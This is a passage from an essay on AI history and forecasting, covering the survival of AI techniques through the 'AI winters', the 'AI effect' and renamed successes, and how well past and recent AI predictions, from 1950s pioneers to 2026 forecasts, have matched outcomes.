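Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, started work on reading handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using ZIP codes supplied by the US Postal Service. Its researchers applied neural networks to the task and designed special chips to run them. After field trials, NCR built the technology into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. The technique took ten years to get from the *Nature* paper to the market, a period that includes the whole of the second winter as conventionally dated.

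Researchers found other uses in the same period. Sevilla and colleagues cite Dean Pomerleau's 1988 paper on a network that steered a vehicle, published a year after DARPA gave up on its own autonomous vehicle. They also cite Gerald Tesauro's 1992 paper on a network that learned backgammon by playing against itself.

### How much was just faster hardware?

A sceptic could reply that these were narrow tasks that would have improved anyway as computers got cheaper. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers. In *Robot* (1998), he particularly credited progress in chess to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could explore.

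Early tests support this. A program needed about six times the speed to search one level deeper, and each extra level was worth about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Each doubling of speed was therefore worth

200 ÷ log₂(6) ≈ 77 points

If hardware speed doubled every two years, that alone would have added about 39 points a year in the 1970s, well over half of the measured gain. Grace attributes about half of the progress over the longer run to hardware, though the estimates are noisy.

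Software mattered too. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, at the speeds of older computers. On an ordinary 1997 PC, Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov. PC programs did not actually reach that level until about 2006, so better software could have brought PCs to it about nine years sooner. But more money would not necessarily have produced that software, because Stockfish's developers refine it by running thousands of test games on fast modern machines.

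Chess programs also ran on unusually powerful computers. Most AI programs had about the same computing power in 1990 as in 1960, roughly a million instructions per second, because as prices fell, researchers mainly got more computers rather than more powerful ones. Large companies lent their best machines for chess because the game was prestigious. Progress in chess is therefore weak evidence about robotics or common-sense reasoning, and Dr. Dobb's predicted that the brute-force methods used in chess would do little for robots or expert systems.

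The sceptic's argument explains why a winter need not stop progress: AI researchers could use faster chips that other customers had paid for. It also gives forecasters a reason not to assume that the same would happen today. Sevilla and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2022 training computation for most notable systems doubled every 5.7 months, much faster than hardware improved. The two growth rates are

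before 2010: 2^(12 ÷ 21.3) ≈ 1.5 times a year

2010–2022: 2^(12 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 4.3 times a year

Developers could sustain the second rate of growth only by spending more on each new system. If their budgets stopped growing, training computation would still increase as hardware got cheaper, but much more slowly.

### Did the winters delay neural networks?

People kept working on all of the measured tasks. Research that nobody funded would leave no ratings or products, so steady progress on those tasks can't rule out a delay in the unfunded research.

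Neural networks are the best candidate for an area of AI that stopped improving when money and attention fell. By the 1980s, AI textbooks had dropped them entirely and most computer science departments had pushed them out. Much of the work moved to psychology and engineering. Despite a burst of interest in the mid-1990s, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

Funding alone doesn't explain the timing, though. Neural networks were missing from the textbooks during the expert-systems boom, when AI had plenty of money, and returned after the bust. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in older methods made room for new ones. If so, the second winter may have helped neural networks while making grants scarcer.

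More money would still have bought more computation. On the trend before 2010, a tenfold increase took

log₂(10) × 21.3 months ≈ 71 months

or about six years. A laboratory in 1990 with ten times the usual budget could therefore have trained a network that others could not afford until about 1996. That makes a delay of several years plausible if computation was the main obstacle, but networks also needed large amounts of training data, which were hard to find before the web.

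The years just before the deep-learning boom offer more direct evidence. Researchers had described the value of graphics chips for machine learning by 2005 and were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006. By 2010 they had built networks as deep as AlexNet, the image-recognition system usually credited with starting the boom in 2012. The main ingredients were available several years before most of the field took them up. The delay was probably due partly to neglect and partly to the ordinary time it takes to make a method work. Yearly counts of neural-network researchers and of their rejected grant applications would help show how much each contributed.

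## What becomes of AI techniques once they work?

Many AI techniques have stayed in use under other names, which can make the field's record look worse than it is. People use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works, but this happens less consistently than the sayings about it suggest. Some techniques lost the AI label because they had disappointed, others never had it, and machine learning has gained it since the 2010s. A technique can also stay in use without ever doing what its developers promised, so not every technique still in use is a success.

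### Who said it?

The shortest version of the idea is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter attributed in 1979 to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC laboratory. Tesler corrected the quotation in his *CV*, where he gave the original, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version describes the scope of a research field, whereas Tesler was describing people who think intelligence makes humans special and therefore decide that anything a machine or an animal can do doesn't count as intelligence.

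In their books, Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman attribute the complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". All three cite a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) could trace the attribution back only to October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer made it after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may well have said it, but no one seems to have found a record from his lifetime.

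The historian Pamela McCorduck's version is more reliably attributed. She wrote in 1979 that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

O'Toole also found at least eight similar remarks from 1982 to 1985, including "If it's useful, it isn't AI". Researchers were making this complaint while the expert-systems boom was still growing, so they didn't invent it to explain away the bust.

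Some researchers defined AI in a way that made the effect unavoidable. Donald Michie reported in 1971 that Bertram Raphael had called AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined it as the study of getting computers to do things that people were, for the moment, better at. Under these definitions, a solved problem leaves the field even if nobody treats it unfairly. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics, such as factoring polynomials, which moved from AI to the study of algorithms after researchers made great progress on it.

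At least four processes give rise to these sayings. People may raise the standard for intelligence, drop a name that has become embarrassing, build a technique into a larger product, or keep a line of work outside the field while it develops.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the best-known case of a rising standard. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, saw "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. McDermott had warned of an AI winter in 1984, and a year before the match he had told his students that computers would not challenge the best players for many years.

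Even IBM avoided describing Deep Blue, its chess computer, as AI. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), a workshop paper, reports that IBM's web pages about the matches hardly mentioned AI and that its FAQ answered "no" to the question in the paper's title. The paper argues that this answer was inaccurate and typical of a habit that harms the field. AI later became something worth advertising, and *Deep Blue*, a more recent page on IBM's website, presents the same machine's victory as heralding a future in which supercomputers and AI could simulate human thinking.

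Critics mostly objected that Deep Blue had won by brute force. A 1997 column on the Washington Examiner's website defined AI as getting a machine to imitate human thinking, and called that approach "a bust at chess". McDermott thought the brute-force objection was wrong, because any real explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as a single neuron presumably isn't. A machine can therefore be intelligent even if its individual steps look unintelligent.

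"Brute force" is also an incomplete description of Deep Blue. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, put its branching factor, the average number of continuations it had to follow at each move, at four or five. IBM doubled the machine's speed between the 1996 and 1997 matches. With a branching factor of b, doubling the speed extends the search by

log 2 ÷ log b

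moves, which is 0.5 if b is 4 and about 0.43 if b is 5. Half a move seemed too little to explain the change that grandmasters saw in Deep Blue's play, so Simon and Seirawan credited most of the improvement to better chess knowledge. Their argument covers only one year's improvement, though. Most of the machine's strength may still have come from its speed.

McDermott himself called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, and it couldn't discuss the game it had just won. This objection is much better, and it doesn't depend on how the machine chose its moves.

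Other people wanted harder tests. AAAI's 1997 collection of workshop papers, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, includes "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". The next year Selmer Bringsjord, who taught logic and AI, published "Chess Is Too Easy". According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Blues for Deep Blue* (1998), he thought computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly but would never be their creators' intellectual equals.

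Not everyone who was unimpressed had changed the test after a machine passed it. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, wanted chess to do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics, as a simple case for studying general principles, and that comparison dates from 1965. McCarthy thought computer chess went wrong around 1969, when programmers stopped making their programs pick out promising moves and relied on speed to examine them all. This worked because a chess position has only about 40 possible moves, while Go has up to 361. He suggested tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

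### Rules under other names

People stopped using the name "expert systems" because the systems had disappointed, not because they had worked too well. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that promoters in the 1980s had often offered the name as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence".

After the bust, the new name was awkward too. Haigh reports in a later column for Communications of the ACM that rule-based automation became "business logic" in the 1990s. Rules also became central to network security. Senator recalls that when funding dries up, researchers' grant proposals avoid the term AI and use synonyms such as "machine intelligence" and "automated cognition", or related terms such as "decision support" and "optimization".

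Some companies changed their products along with their names. According to *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who helped an expert-systems company raise money, Intellicorp moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, which suited its software better. The two were related, since frames, Marvin Minsky's scheme for representing knowledge, closely resembled object-oriented programming. But counting Intellicorp's later sales as a success for expert systems would be generous.

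Rules also became part of larger products, where customers had no reason to think about them separately. Senator gives the example of Oracle's database software, which added rule processing as a feature. This suited businesses such as airlines, where several employees may handle the same booking over several days. An airline therefore depends mainly on its database. Any rules have to work closely with that database, so a stand-alone expert system would not have suited it.

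The techniques could also outlast the companies that sold them. Inference Corporation, which no longer exists, based its main product, ART, on OPS5. OPS5 was the rule language used for XCON, the program that configured DEC's computers. ART in turn influenced CLIPS, a tool that NASA developed in the mid-1980s.

*Artificial Intelligence*, an online notebook entry, gives a more familiar example. Phones plan complicated routes so well that people constantly rely on them, but nobody thinks of a phone as a mind. The entry lists planning, scheduling and chess among the topics that once seemed to belong to AI and "became just part of computing".

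### Work outside the boundary

Neural networks lost the name AI when they were out of favour and regained it after they worked, the reverse of the usual saying that techniques stop being called AI once they work. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the term "artificial intelligence", listed "neuron nets" as an area of interest. By 1983, Rich's textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded.

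People who kept working on neural networks generally described their work as pattern recognition or machine learning. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition had always had a largely separate research community, much of it in engineering schools. If so, part of this work was never AI, and nobody needed to rename it. The separation lasted until at least 2011, when Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference and invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

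In the 1970s, ARPA classed its speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not class Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group that way. A count of AI's successes therefore depends on whose classification is used. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a talk on AI as a brand, argues more generally that whether a project was labelled AI depended more on its people, institutions and funders than on its technical content.

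Even AI researchers didn't agree on where the field's boundary lay. McDermott wrote in 1997 that the field had added both neural networks and hidden Markov models (the statistical method behind IBM's speech recognition) to its toolkit, and described them as techniques that worked some of the time.

### What happened to the early expert systems?

Most of the commercial expert systems that Gill (1995) tracked in *Early Expert-Systems* fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them between 1987 and 1992. About a third continued to thrive. Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the applications in a 1987 catalogue, then gathered detailed information on each one. The result is evidence against the idea that expert systems quietly succeeded under other names, because in that case most of them should have stayed in use.

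If all of them were in use in 1987, the share that survived each year was about

(1/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.80

so roughly one in five went out of use every year.

Gill blames the technology less than most accounts of the bust do. In Gill's account, users didn't accept the systems, companies couldn't keep the developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. The systems had generally met their technical and economic objectives. Gill calls these issues managerial, but some were probably technical too. A large set of interacting rules is hard to maintain after the person who wrote it leaves, and that is partly a weakness of the method.

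The survival rate could be wrong in either direction. Systems are easier to trace by telephone at companies that are still in business, which would make the rate too high. But a company might have retired an expert system and moved its rules into a database, in which case the technique survived even though the system didn't. It's also hard to say whether losing two-thirds was unusual without knowing how much ordinary business software from 1987 was still running five years later.

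Published descriptions make expert systems look more successful. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use, with 97% of the papers dating from 1986 or later. But a paper shows only that a system was running when someone wrote about it. If Gill's survival rate applied to all 440, about 150 would still have been running five years later.

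### Machine learning becomes AI

Since the 2010s, techniques have more often been renamed as AI than renamed as something else. Neural-network specialists had preferred terms such as "machine learning", "deep learning" and "big data", partly because the AI winter had stigmatized the term "artificial intelligence". Wooldridge wrote that many machine-learning experts would be "surprised and possibly irritated" to find the AI label on their work. Haigh thinks this claim was already out of date when Wooldridge's book came out in 2021.

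In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh notes that the computer industry, which usually invents new names for old ideas, instead applied the old name "artificial intelligence" to new technologies. He believes it did so because the public already knew the term from films and novels, whereas "machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, agrees with an earlier essay that the name came to machine learning from outside, through funding initiatives and public communication. The two explanations are compatible, since funders and publicists would naturally choose a term the public already knew.

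IBM changed its approach even earlier. It had answered "no" when asked whether Deep Blue used AI, but it branded Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as AI.

Companies also call ordinary products AI. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, sellers claim to use AI in washing machines, and the people who use the term have not defined it. Programs that play Go, translate text, recommend products and match photographs of faces are different technologies. Bender (2026) argues that calling them all AI is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that they are a single technology. A rise in the number of products sold as AI is therefore weak evidence that software has become more capable.

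Haigh's main criticism is that the AI label leads customers to expect abilities that a product lacks. People have learned from science fiction to think of intelligent computers as rigidly logical and factual. The lawyer Steven Schwartz might have been more careful with ChatGPT if it had been called a text predictor. He submitted a brief citing court cases that it had made up, and when the other side questioned them, he asked ChatGPT for copies, which it also made up.

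This criticism was strongest against the first chatbots, which couldn't look anything up, and it weakens as the systems come closer to fitting the name. Haigh also argues that the label makes warnings about human extinction sound plausible, since people who heard "large language models will kill us all" would ask how. That may explain why people find such warnings easy to believe, but it has little bearing on whether the warnings are right.

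### When should a renamed success count?

Taking the AI effect into account can correct the mistaken claim that AI produced nothing useful during the second winter, when it produced dictation software and machines that read cheques. But people can also use the effect to excuse almost any failure, because some part of a failed project nearly always survives somewhere. To tell a real success from an excuse, a forecaster should look up what the developers promised at the time, then check whether anyone delivered it and whether the same technique was responsible.

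| Case | Original goal | Was it met? | By the same technique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Beat the world chess champion | Yes, in 1997 | Yes, mainly search |
| Chess as AI's fruit fly | Learn general principles of intelligence | Mostly not, in McCarthy's view | Not applicable |
| Cheque readers | Read handwritten digits | Yes, commercially from 1996 | Yes, neural networks |
| Dictation software | Transcribe ordinary speech | Yes, by the late 1990s | No, statistics replaced hand-written knowledge |
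| Business logic | Match human experts | Mostly not | Yes, if-then rules |

The cheque readers are the clearest case of an AI success that went by another name. Researchers set out to read digits with neural networks and succeeded. Their work deserves credit as AI even though many of them would have called it pattern recognition.

Business software still applies rules, but that doesn't vindicate the claims made for expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, who promoted them, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the decisions of a highly capable professional. The technique survived because companies used it for much easier tasks, such as having a database refuse an order when a customer is over their credit limit, which doesn't take a credit analyst's judgment.

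Whether dictation software counts as a success depends on the forecast. In 1977 the linguist Yorick Wilks observed that nearly all AI language programs strongly emphasised knowledge, but Jelinek's group succeeded with statistics. A forecaster who had predicted that computers would transcribe speech was therefore right, even if they had wrongly expected hand-written knowledge to make it possible. Dictation should count as a success in forecasts of capabilities, but it should not be credited to the knowledge-based approach when judging whether a research programme will succeed.

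A project's survival is weak evidence that its method works. In the 1980s Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand until the program could learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. A private company still develops Cyc, which has grown to 30 million rules, but the program never began learning the rest by itself. Large language models do acquire much of their knowledge from text, but they do it by training on enormous amounts of text rather than starting from hand-written facts. Their success is evidence that Lenat's goal was worthwhile, but it doesn't show that his method was working.

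Forecasters who count the successful AI techniques that ended up in databases and phones also need to count the abandoned projects that went by names like "decision support". Otherwise, they will make AI's record look better than it was.

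## Have AI forecasters always promised too much?

AI forecasters have not always promised too much. Some of the field's leading researchers promised far too much about human-level AI in the 1950s and 1960s, but few experts repeated those promises over the next two decades. Forecasts from surveys and forecasting contests in 2021–2023 mostly underestimated progress in language and mathematics, so lowering them to allow for hype would have made them less accurate.

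### What the pioneers predicted

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the familiar story of AI hype against its original sources. He did the study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to doubt current predictions. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973.

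Some predictions from those years deserve their reputation for overoptimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed the date back sixteen years, expecting a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

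Two of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered being more cautious than he was.

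The other is Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and face-to-face services, and so may not have meant human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better, as long as the machines' lead is larger elsewhere. Simon's expectation that people would still have work in 1980 is therefore compatible with his claim that machines would be able to do all of it, and that claim was wrong.

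Other prominent scientists were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Most early AI papers gave no dates for human-level AI. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the famous quotations may come from an unusually optimistic minority.

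A 1972 survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. In Muehlhauser's account, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. The first group's forecasts had failed by 1992, and the second group's by 2022. Most respondents were therefore too optimistic, but nearly three-quarters expected a wait of more than 20 years, far longer than the forecast quoted in *Life*.

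The boom of the 1980s is poor evidence that forecasters repeated the same mistake. Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. A collection of published predictions that he examined contains only three about human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Promoters of expert systems did promise too much, but they promised software that could match a specialist within one subject.

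### Why collections of predictions mislead

That collection has 65 predictions, and people often use it to argue that AI forecasters never learn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, had contractors assemble it. Muehlhauser sorted the predictions and found that most came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew one another through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011–12. Together they make up

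(5 + 18 + 23) ÷ 65 ≈ 71%

The eighteen people discussed the future with one another, so their opinions were not independent. The contractors also collected predictions that were easy for them to find. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders was an active member of the futurists' main mailing list. People who knew the machine-learning community might have found different predictions.

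Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used an older version of this collection to compare the predictions that had already failed with the whole set. They found that both groups placed AI a similar number of years after the prediction was made. They inferred that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes, and that current predictions were probably no better than the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow.

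Suppose that 30 people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, ten people expect AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, the results are

| Predicted wait | All predictions | Disproved by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 30 |
| 20 years | 30 | 20 |
| 30 years | 30 | 10 |

In this example, ten-year predictions make up a third of the total but half of the failures, because short predictions come due sooner. The failures therefore look more optimistic than the whole set, even though forecasters never changed their habits. If the two groups look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later forecasters must have made fewer long predictions than earlier ones. The similarity is evidence that forecasts changed, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

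Comparing early and late predictions directly avoids this problem. AI Impacts found that all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the collection's median wait of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would have been

(1/2)^6 ≈ 1.6%

The pioneers in the collection were unusually optimistic. But predictions from before and after 2000 looked much the same, and the 1972 survey was no more optimistic than modern ones. Its median forecast was about fifty years, compared with twenty to forty in most surveys since 2005, though the 1972 respondents had no options between twenty and fifty.

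The similarity across the year 2000 might still seem damning. If people always say "thirty years", they can't be learning much from events. That suspicion has a name, Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. But a constant wait can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening in any given year should always give a median of

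log(0.5) ÷ log(0.97) ≈ 23 years

however many years have passed without one.

### Surveys that expected too little

Researchers can now score forecasts of specific achievements, which is much more informative than waiting for human-level AI. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new, larger sample the same questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared both sets of answers with what had happened. The 2016 group had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group had predicted nine too late and none too early.

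| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Reached, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |

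AI had already reached the poker and Python milestones when the 2022 group predicted them, so some respondents may have assumed the question meant something harder. That can't explain why respondents expected to wait between four and ten years for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey.

Alexander's explanation is that people tend to give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's expected date moved only three years later. A respondent who said an essay-writing program was seven years away would have been close to right in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022. If this explanation is right, the 2016 group may have been partly lucky. The grading is also generous in places, since the first version of ChatGPT invented court cases and was not really more reliable than an expert.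 But a stricter grader would still have to explain why so many errors ran in the same direction.

People with a record of good forecasting also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to forecast language models' scores on MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and MATH, a test with problems from high-school math competitions. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, compared the forecasts with the best scores in June 2022. The forecasters expected 57% on MMLU, and the best score was 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the contestants.

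A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* scored the first 38 questions to come due. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

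These participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually did. A forecaster who had concluded from these misses that experts always overrate new technology would have corrected the AI forecasts in the wrong direction.

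The longest-range forecasts about mathematics did worst of all. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years, or about 2045, and to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. But OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* This was about 24 years earlier than the respondents had predicted less than three years before.

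Even a forecast made the year before looks slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 4% a year. One early success is evidence for those who expected faster progress, though it doesn't refute a probability of 60%.

### Cotra's 2020 estimate

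The date from the most influential model of the period also seems to have been too late. In 2020 Cotra used comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do everything as well as people can. She then projected when developers could afford it. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

The model depends on "effective compute", which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently programs use it. Alexander reviewed the estimate in 2026 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the later data showed growth of 10.7-fold. The model had to cover roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase. At constant rates, that takes

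12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Cotra's own calculation was more complicated, but the example shows how much depends on the growth rate. Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. Her figure relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. *Takeoff speeds update* put newer data into a successor to Cotra's model and moved that model's date for full automation of the economy to around 2030.

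Alexander thinks the method was good but one of its numbers was bad. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method was unsound. One of Cotra's comparisons used all the computation done by every animal brain over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The critic says that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to the truth, and that the nematode figure should have cast doubt on the other estimates because the same process produced them. Alexander had already argued that the extreme comparisons cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date, but the critic was not persuaded. Alexander's point supports the result more than the method, because the errors might not have cancelled out.

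Alexander says the forecast of the early 2050s is about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with what people now expect. No one can check the date itself yet, because human-level AI hasn't arrived, though the forecast growth rate has already proved much too low.

Forecasts based on computing power have also sometimes been too early. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used a similar method and got the late 2020s. The same general approach has therefore produced both 2010, which was clearly too early, and 2040, which now looks late.

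### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent short-range forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%. The median forecast was too high for a test of software repairs (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a test of cybersecurity skills (62% against an actual 82%).

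The forecasters were mostly junior people in AI, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A general discount for hype is meant for forecasters like these, yet their forecasts for the coming year needed little correction. They even underestimated commercial success, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the gap, but tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion. They did overestimate public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

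Forecasts can go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by December the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed five-hour tasks. A model released in February managed tasks of about 12 hours, though the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

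Cotra scored ten other predictions in August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, though people disagreed about whether the agents could write publishable papers. Progress in video was roughly as she had predicted. It was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party, and no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she noted that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

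### Is a discount for hype justified?

A general discount on AI forecasts isn't justified. Doubling every predicted wait, for example, would correct the pioneers' forecasts too little and make the more recent experts' forecasts worse. Simon's twenty years would become forty, which moves the date from 1980 to 2000 and is still too early. The 2023 survey's 27 years for a famous mathematics problem would become 54, which moves the date from 2050 to 2077, when the right answer was 2026.

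Adding a correction in the other direction would also be a mistake. Nearly all the errors of 2021–2023 involve language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to dozens of small ones. Forecasters had also begun to adjust. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new predictions for the following year, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. The recent trend is the best starting point for forecasting test scores and mathematics over the next year or two. In the 2022 tournament, a simple formula that extended existing trends did at least as well as the individual experts.

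Widening the range of dates for human-level AI matters more than moving it later. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Answers to the question about tasks also depended on its format. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities in set years gave answers that implied 34 years. Rewording the question moved the median by more than the five or ten years a forecaster might add to allow for hype.

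The case for discounting a forecast is strongest when it predicts that a system will do a whole job in ordinary conditions. Expert systems fell short of that promise in the 1980s. Respondents to the 2016 survey also expected robotics to advance faster than it did. They thought AI would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Alexander found that it still could not in 2023. In August 2026, AI systems could solve every problem at the Olympiad but were far from being able to plan a wedding, which involves vendors, guests and months of changes. A forecaster could reasonably expect such predictions to come true late, though how late depends on the job.

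Predictions by companies that sell AI also deserve extra scrutiny, because a bold forecast can attract customers and investors, but the scrutiny should focus on the particular claim. For example, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* put the chance at about 6%. It reached that estimate by defining the claim precisely enough to test and working out what AI would have to achieve along the way for the prediction to stay likely, rather than by citing Simon or Minsky.

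## How have predictions of a new AI winter fared?

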